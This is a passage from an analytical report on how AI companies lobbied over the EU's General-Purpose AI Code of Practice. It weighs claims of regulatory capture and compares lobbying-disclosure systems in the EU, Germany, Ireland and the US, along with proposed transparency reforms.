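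Batzdorfer and Santagiustina also point out that organisations with good private access have less need to argue their case in public. Informal access could then replace some formal participation. To detect this, a study should record each company's private contacts, how often it attended the workshops and how much it wrote in its comments.

Gorwa and colleagues doubt that anyone can isolate the effect of lobbying on the final text of an EU law, because too many organisations and officials try to shape it. It is easier to study whether a formal role replaces informal lobbying, since that depends only on whether companies contacted officials more or less often.

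### Capture, or the price of knowing enough

Knowing whether the formal role replaced informal lobbying would not show whether the providers had too much influence. The chairs could have written a weak Code to please the companies even if every private conversation had moved into the workshops, or a strict one despite many private meetings.

Some researchers see the companies' formal role in the rules as a problem in itself. In *How Brussels reproduces Silicon Valley technosolutionism*, Oleart and Flores Moleón (2026) describe the companies as "co-stewards", based on how the three texts they compared divide responsibility. They coded passages in each text for features such as the future it describes, the risks it names and the people it makes responsible. The EU's 2019 ethics guidelines share responsibility among developers, regulators and citizens. Under the Code, providers write their own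 safety frameworks, set the criteria for which systemic risks are acceptable and report on their own models, with the AI Office overseeing them. Oleart and Flores Moleón see a risk of capture in this arrangement.

Oleart and Flores Moleón point to a kind of influence that no list of meetings would show, since a company that sets its own criteria for acceptable risk has power long after the lobbying ends. But the texts alone can't show that companies asked for this arrangement. Regulators in other fields also make companies assess their own risks, because the companies know their products best. The comparison with the 2019 guidelines, which Oleart and Flores Moleón prefer, also complicates their argument. Industry had seats on the group that wrote those guidelines, and critics dismissed the result as "ethics washing".

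Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, used earlier research and media reports to list 27 mechanisms by which companies can capture regulation, such as lobbying and hiring former officials. They then read 100 news articles and found 249 instances of these mechanisms. The most common categories were attempts to shape public debate and knowledge, and violations or contentious readings of existing law. The argument that most often accompanied them was that regulation stifles innovation.

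The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight* says the articles date from around the time of four events: the trilogue on the AI Act and the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. Journalists write about lobbying at such moments, so the total of 249 instances reflects news coverage as well as companies' behaviour. Birhane and colleagues say that their study is descriptive and does not measure the extent of capture. The instances are therefore best read as a catalogue of tactics. A company may use several of them and still lose, as Aleph Alpha and Mistral did when they opposed binding duties on models.

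The paper also overstates how much the Code was weakened when it says that each stage diluted it until protections for human rights were optional. The second draft was stricter than the first on copyright in datasets. The third draft made it optional for providers to consider risks to fundamental rights, but the final Code requires them to do so.

An older set of interviews shows why people disagree about the word "capture". For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on US AI policy in early 2024. They count a policy as captured only if it goes against the public interest and industry influence caused it. Most of the experts did not think US policy on general-purpose AI had been captured at that time, though many worried about how much influence the industry had. In 15 of the interviews, experts named agenda-setting, meaning influence over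 which problems politicians discuss, as a channel for that influence.

The interviews are now mainly of historical interest, since American policy has changed a great deal, and they did not concern the Code. The definition is still useful because it sets out what critics would have to prove. For the optional treatment of discrimination in the third draft, for example, they would have to show that the change harmed the public and that the chairs made it because of the companies. The experts named 14 different goals for AI regulation, from preventing harm to competitiveness, so even whether the change harmed the public would be hard to agree on.

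The argument for involving industry closely is that regulators lack information. A food safety agency can test an ingredient itself or ask independent scientists to do it, but a banking regulator needs information about risks that banks mostly hold. For the most capable AI models, the AI Office's position was closer to the banking regulator's. Wei and colleagues accept that some industry participation is inevitable and desirable, particularly when it gives regulators technical expertise.

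The providers also had to be willing to use the Code. The day after its publication, Meta, Google and OpenAI had not yet decided whether to sign, according to Agence Europe's *Following publication of code of practice on AI models, sector's major players*. The Commission had not secured those signatures in advance, even after the chairs had dropped the check on datasets. Defenders of the compromise can argue that without signatures, the AI Office would have had to judge each company's own methods. It would go slightly too far to say that a code nobody signs protects no one, because the Act's duties bind every provider, signatory or not.

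Critics who allege capture and defenders of the Code can both accept that the AI Office needed information from providers and that providers used their position to weaken the Code. They disagree about whether the AI Office had to depend on the companies as much as it did, and about how much a provider's signature was worth.

Critics can say that the EU depends on companies' expertise because it chose to write detailed rules before it had enough experts of its own. Wei and colleagues recommended building technical expertise in government and civil society for this reason. Defenders can reply that waiting would have left providers with legal duties and no agreed way to meet them. The AI Office now has the Scientific Panel to advise it and can demand information. If the Office's own knowledge grows but companies keep as large a role in interpreting the Code, a lack of expertise will no longer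 explain that role.

Meta's refusal to sign the Code provides a partial test of whether a stricter Code with fewer signatories would have protected people better. If the AI Office can hold Meta to the same standard as the signatories using the Act alone, the concessions that the chairs made to win signatures achieved very little. If Meta ends up with weaker safeguards than the signatories, or the AI Office spends years arguing with it over what the Act requires, the signatures mattered a good deal.

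## What further disclosure would show, and what it would cost

Most of what providers asked for while the chairs were drafting the Code is still private in Brussels, but some of it is public elsewhere. Lobbyists in Germany have to upload their important papers, lobbyists in Ireland have to name the officials they contacted, and US agencies publish the comments they receive on proposed rules online.

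### One paper under five systems

Suppose a draft rule would make model providers report near misses (incidents that almost caused serious harm). A provider emails the head of the unit writing the rule a five-page paper, arguing that companies should report only confirmed incidents and supplying a replacement sentence for the draft. No meeting follows. In the EU, the head of unit works in the AI Office. In the other countries, the official works for the national government and the rule is national.

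| System | Would the public learn of the contact? | Would the public see the proposed wording? | When? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Transparency Register | No, only that the company lobbies on the AI Act | No, unless someone requests the paper and the Commission still holds it | Possibly never |
| German Lobbyregister | Yes, with the date and the ministry but not the official's name | Yes, if the company counts the paper as important | Between the same day and about eight weeks later, judging by real entries |
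| Irish lobbying returns | Yes, with the subject and the officials' names | Only if the company adds a link or quotes it | After a four-month reporting period ends |
| US federal lobbying reports | Probably not | No | Reports come out every quarter |
| US rulemaking docket | Yes, if the company files the paper as a comment | Yes | Usually before the agency decides |

If the provider had also met the head of unit in Brussels, the Commission would have had to publish minutes within two weeks, but not the paper.

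US lobbying reports would probably leave the email out because the law covers contact with Congress, the White House and senior or politically appointed officials, and a head of unit is usually a career civil servant. For contacts that the law covers, lobbyists pick a broad issue from a list, such as trade or defence, and give details in a free-text field. Tanglis and O'Grady (2026) searched that field for mentions of AI and data centres in *Generative Influence*, a report for the consumer group Public Citizen. They note that this misses a lobbyist who writes "energy infrastructure" but talks about data centres.

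A docket is the online file for a proposed US rule. A federal agency generally has to invite written comments on its proposal and consider them before it decides. Most agencies post the comments on a single public website, according to *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026). If a company emails an official privately instead of filing a comment, the docket may have no record of it.

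### What German and Irish entries show about the Code

The invented paper closely resembles a real one. On 8 April 2025 Microsoft sent the German economics ministry *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, with 12 sets of suggested amendments. One would have made reporting near misses voluntary, and another proposed new wording for what providers must say about a model's architecture. The participants had sent the chairs their last comments about a week earlier, so Microsoft was still making its case to a government with a seat on the AI Board after the formal channel had closed.

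The public can read the paper because Germany tightened its register in 2024. The bill published by the Bundestag (2023) extended the rules to contacts with ministry staff from heads of division upwards. It also required lobbyists to name the draft law they are working on and upload papers "of fundamental importance" to their lobbying. Emails count as contact, and a guide for civil society groups by the Allianz "Rechtssicherheit für politische Willensbildung" gives the example of one email to 30 members of parliament.

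Microsoft's entry in the Lobbyregister, *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)* (2026), lists eight papers, 41 pages in all, sent to two ministries between December 2024 and March 2026. One of them, the two-page *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act’s second draft*, dated 10 February 2025, contains the phrase "demonstrate proof of compliance". Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl quoted that phrase in April 2025 from papers they described as confidential. They had probably seen this paper or a closely related one, and the version in the German register seems to have been public since February 2025.

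Google registered its work on the Code separately. The Lobbyregister's *Erarbeitung von Sicherheitsstandards für KI-Modelle und Sicherstellung von internationaler Harmonisierung* (2025) lists six papers, 130 pages in all:

| Sent | Recipient | Length | What else was happening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 October 2024 | Economics ministry | 11 pages | First workshop for providers, the same day |
| 15 January 2025 | Economics ministry | 102 pages | Deadline for comments on the second draft |
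| 17 February | Members of parliament | 1 page | The chairs were writing the third draft |
| 17 February | Finance ministry | 7 pages and 2 pages | |
| 25 February | Digital and transport ministry | 7 pages | Two weeks before the third draft |

The 102-page paper is probably a copy of Google's formal comments to the AI Office, given its date and length. If so, anyone can read comments in a German register that the AI Office has not published. The dates show that Google used formal and informal channels at the same time, but not whether it would have written to Berlin less often without the workshops.

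Publication was sometimes slow. The Lobbyregister version of 10 March 2025 included the January paper, 54 days after Google sent it and one day before the chairs published the third draft. That left opponents too little time to answer it before the draft came out. The reference numbers seem to contain upload dates. If so, Microsoft's paper of 8 April went online the same day, while Google's paper to members of parliament took six weeks.

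Other entries contain much less detail. OpenAI's entry, the Lobbyregister's *OpenAI Ireland Ltd* (2026), attaches no papers and lists its aim on the AI Act as innovative and competitive AI regulation in Germany and Europe, a description general enough for almost any company. A consultancy, GC Germany, contacts members of parliament and ministry staff for OpenAI, according to the Lobbyregister's *Umsetzung des EU AI Acts (2024/1689) in nationale Gesetzgebung* (2025). Bitkom, a German digital trade association to which OpenAI belongs, reports working on the Code in the Lobbyregister's *Konkretisierung des AI Acts auf EU-Ebene* (2026) but also lists no papers. OpenAI and Bitkom may have sent none, or none that they considered fundamental, which lobbyists largely judge for themselves.

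Irish returns disclose more about meetings than German register entries do. In one, lobbying.ie's *OpenAI Ireland Ltd. (OpenAI)*, the company gives the dates of two virtual meetings, 13 January and 18 March. In another, it reports that a delegation led by Simon Harris, Ireland's deputy prime minister, visited its San Francisco headquarters. German entries list papers but no meetings, so Aleph Alpha's 12 meetings with ministers and state secretaries would still be missing from the register today.

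The Irish returns disclose less about the content of lobbying. The employers' group Ibec reported one email and one submission on the Code, and referred readers to a general page on its website (lobbying.ie, *Ibec*). The American Chamber of Commerce, by contrast, linked directly to its submission on Ireland's AI bill (lobbying.ie, *American Chamber of Commerce Ireland*). Each return groups together all the officials contacted on a subject and includes a warning that they may not all have taken part in every contact, so readers often cannot tell who attended which meeting.

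### Reforms that would reveal contact

Campaigners have long asked for a lobbying footprint, a published list of the contacts and submissions behind a particular rule. It would let researchers separate lobbying on the Code from lobbying on other laws, which most EU counts of lobbying do not allow. *lobby transparency in the EU* (Kergueno, 2024) treats a footprint as one of four standards for good lobbying rules. Kergueno found that only five Member States and two EU institutions required contacts to be published.

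German experience suggests that officials, not lobbyists, should define what each footprint covers. Microsoft filed its papers on the Code under the AI Act, Google filed its papers under the Code, and Bitkom described its work as making the Act more specific. Someone who searches for the Code by name would miss all eight of Microsoft's papers. The Commission could avoid this by giving every rule a number and asking lobbyists to quote it. The Code would have needed a number too, even though it is not a law.

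Publishing position papers would close a more serious gap. Officials held OpenAI's 2022 paper for nine months before the public saw it. If the two-week deadline for managers' minutes had also applied to papers, Google's January objections would have been online about six weeks before the third draft. The AI Office seems to have already written minutes of the provider workshops, so it would only need to publish them.

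Extending disclosure to all AI Office staff would be harder. The Commission's rules apply only down to heads of unit. In Germany, LobbyControl urged the Bundestag to cover all staff in the ministries' specialist units, as the governing parties had promised, but the law stopped at heads of division. Since August 2026, much of the contact between AI Office specialists and providers has been supervisory. A duty to publish every email would bury the few that concern the rules under routine exchanges, some of them confidential. A better test would be whether a company is asking officials of any grade to change a rule or their interpretation of it.

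Council contacts matter more for laws than for the Code. The EU institutions can't easily make Member States disclose what their ministries receive, though any government can act alone, as Germany did. But if only Germany does, outsiders will see more of the lobbying in Berlin than in Paris, and may conclude that Berlin was lobbied more. Kergueno counted 12 Member States with virtually no rules on lobbying or only voluntary ones, and wants common EU rules for this reason.

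Having companies declare a lobbying budget for each law would be the least useful reform on this list. A lobbyist who discusses the AI Act and data protection in one meeting has no sensible way to divide the cost between them. OpenAI's German entry puts its lobbying staff in 2025 at the equivalent of a quarter of a full-time post. It names six people as lobbyists, so on average each spent under two hours a week on this work. Much of the at least €180,000 that the company declared probably went on consultants or other costs, and splitting it between two policy aims would add more guesswork. The US reports don't divide spending by issue either. Asking companies to rank the rules they worked on most would be more useful.

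Conflict-of-interest declarations would cost very little, because only three organisations supported the drafting of the Code. Publishing the bidders' answers about conflicts would show whether Wavestone and Intellera had disclosed their ties to providers. The Commission could also ask for declarations from academics who join as individuals. Ireland's lobbying return form has a heading for current or former public officials. A similar heading would help in Brussels, where meeting lists omit lobbyists' names.

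Faster replies to document requests would help historians more than participants. The full procedure can take about 12 weeks, slightly longer than the gap between the second and third drafts. Halving the time limits would still have left participants only about six weeks to use a document. Requests would work better as a check on what the AI Office had left out of a footprint. The footprint would also make requests easier, because requesters could name the documents they wanted.

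### Reforms that would help to show influence

All these measures would show the public who contacted whom, and some would show what the company wanted, but none would show why officials changed a text. Wei and colleagues relied on interviews for their study of US policy partly because most information about industry influence is not public.

Lobbying papers and drafts of the Code together allow a partial test of Microsoft's influence. Researchers could check each of Microsoft's 12 sets of amendments against the final Code and count the rejected requests as well as the accepted ones, which Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl did not do for the Digital Omnibus. For example, Microsoft asked the chairs to stop treating harmful manipulation as a compulsory risk, but the final Code kept it as one.

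A success in such a test would still need careful interpretation. For example, Google's one-page *AI Act Code of Practice*, sent to members of the German parliament on 17 February 2025, complained about "unclear" checks on datasets. Three weeks later, the third draft weakened those checks. But German MPs had no part in writing the Code, so this paper is unlikely to have been the cause.

A log of comments, with the drafters' reasons for accepting or rejecting each main request, would come closest to showing influence. With such a log, the chairs would have had to explain why they narrowed the checks on datasets, and rights holders could have challenged the explanation before the chairs deleted the checks.

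The AI Office already collects comments in a form suited to a log. Participants answered an online survey, and each response has an identification number and a submission time. These details appear in copies that participants published themselves, such as COMMUNIA's *WG 1* (2025) and the response of ACT (2024), an association of app developers. To publish the roughly 1,000 forms, officials would mainly need to remove personal data and check claims of confidentiality. Replying with reasons would take longer, about six months' work for one person at an hour per form. Officials could save time by grouping their answers by issue, since many participants objected to the same clauses.

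Officials' written reasons may not show what influenced them. In a study of 854 US federal rules that Tran and colleagues describe, about two-thirds of the agencies' citations of comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments they had rejected, especially those from well-resourced groups. The study's explanation is that agencies want a record they can defend in court. An official who has decided to please a company can also find a respectable reason afterwards. A log would give the drafters' account of their decision, which may not be the true one, but outsiders could compare it with the dates, the drafts and the companies' papers.

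### Do such rules change behaviour?

Rules change what companies disclose, as the surge of new entries in the Transparency Register in 2025 showed. In Germany, Microsoft, Google and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, all first listed their aims on the AI Act or the Code between 26 and 28 June 2024. These organisations disagree on many issues, so a legal deadline is the most likely reason for the timing.

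There is less evidence that disclosure makes companies lobby less or ask for different things. Microsoft kept sending papers to Berlin for over a year after the public could read them, and Google continued to ask for a fundamental revision of the Code. In the United States, the number of lobbyists who mentioned AI issues in their reports rose from 1,332 in 2022 to 3,570 in 2025, according to Tanglis and O'Grady. Growing interest in AI would have outweighed any deterrent effect, so these figures don't rule one out.

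Commenting in public doesn't seem to make companies argue more carefully. Tran and colleagues analysed 2,664 substantive comments on 40 American proposals and requests for information about AI. Comments from civil society groups and universities cited more than twice as many sources as business comments of the same length. The study did not compare companies' public comments with their private papers, which may be better or worse. A company may also leave its best evidence out of a public comment because competitors will read it.

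Voluntary systems are weaker because, according to Kergueno, the contacts they publish often give an incomplete picture. The differences between Microsoft's entry and OpenAI's suggest that disclosure is also often incomplete when a law lets lobbyists decide which papers matter.

### The costs

Small groups worry that they will spend their time on forms, but uploading a submission they have already written takes only a few minutes. KIRA, a small German non-profit, explains in six sentences that it lobbied for binding duties on general-purpose AI and asked the German government to approve the final AI Act. This tells the public more than OpenAI's entry does. The Allianz advises civil society groups to register even when they do not have to, so that nobody can accuse them of hiding something.

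Financial declarations are a bigger burden, and the EU could reasonably simplify them for small organisations. But it should not base an exemption on staff numbers alone, because Mistral was still tiny when it met the head of a Commission department.

Trade secrets and security are reasons to black out parts of a paper, but rarely all of it. Microsoft argues at length in its papers that the Code would force providers to reveal trade secrets, yet the papers reveal no obvious ones. Google marked its 2026 comments on another EU code, about labelling AI-generated content, "Attorney-client privilege", but the document is in the German register. The heading may have been a mistake or left over from an internal draft, but it shows that officials should read a document before accepting its confidentiality label. They could ask the company to mark the sensitive sentences and explain how publishing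 them would cause harm.

It is harder to stop lobbying from moving to channels that nobody records. In Brussels, a company can avoid minutes by sending an email. A rule that covers every medium, as the Irish returns do, would remove that advantage, but officials and lobbyists could still agree not to report a conversation. Exemptions can also let lobbyists avoid disclosure. The law published by the Bundestag (2024) exempts answers to its members' direct requests for information or expertise, much as the EU does. Such an exemption should not cover answers that propose new wording for a rule.

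Lobbying through formal procedures can also go unreported. Tanglis and O'Grady note that data centre companies increasingly lobby through the US energy regulator's stakeholder process, which does not appear in lobbying reports. The provider workshops on the Code raised the same problem. Some lobbyists also think disclosure can harm open debate. degepol, the German association of political consultants, told the Bundestag that most of its members thought the 2023 reform's effect on political communication could harm democracy. That concern may justify protecting officials' own deliberations, but companies should expect the text they propose for a public rule to be made public.

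Disclosure also achieves little if nobody reads it. Microsoft's February paper seems to have been in the German register for over two months when two specialist campaign groups described its arguments as confidential. One of those groups had advised the Bundestag on the register's rules. Reading disclosures is getting easier, though. Tran and colleagues used a language model to extract citations from their 2,664 comments, and about four in five of those it found were correct. A similar tool could list every request to change a given clause, provided researchers checked a sample by hand. The AI Office could also send the log to the roughly 1,000 people who took part in the drafting, many of whom know the clauses well enough to notice a weak reason.
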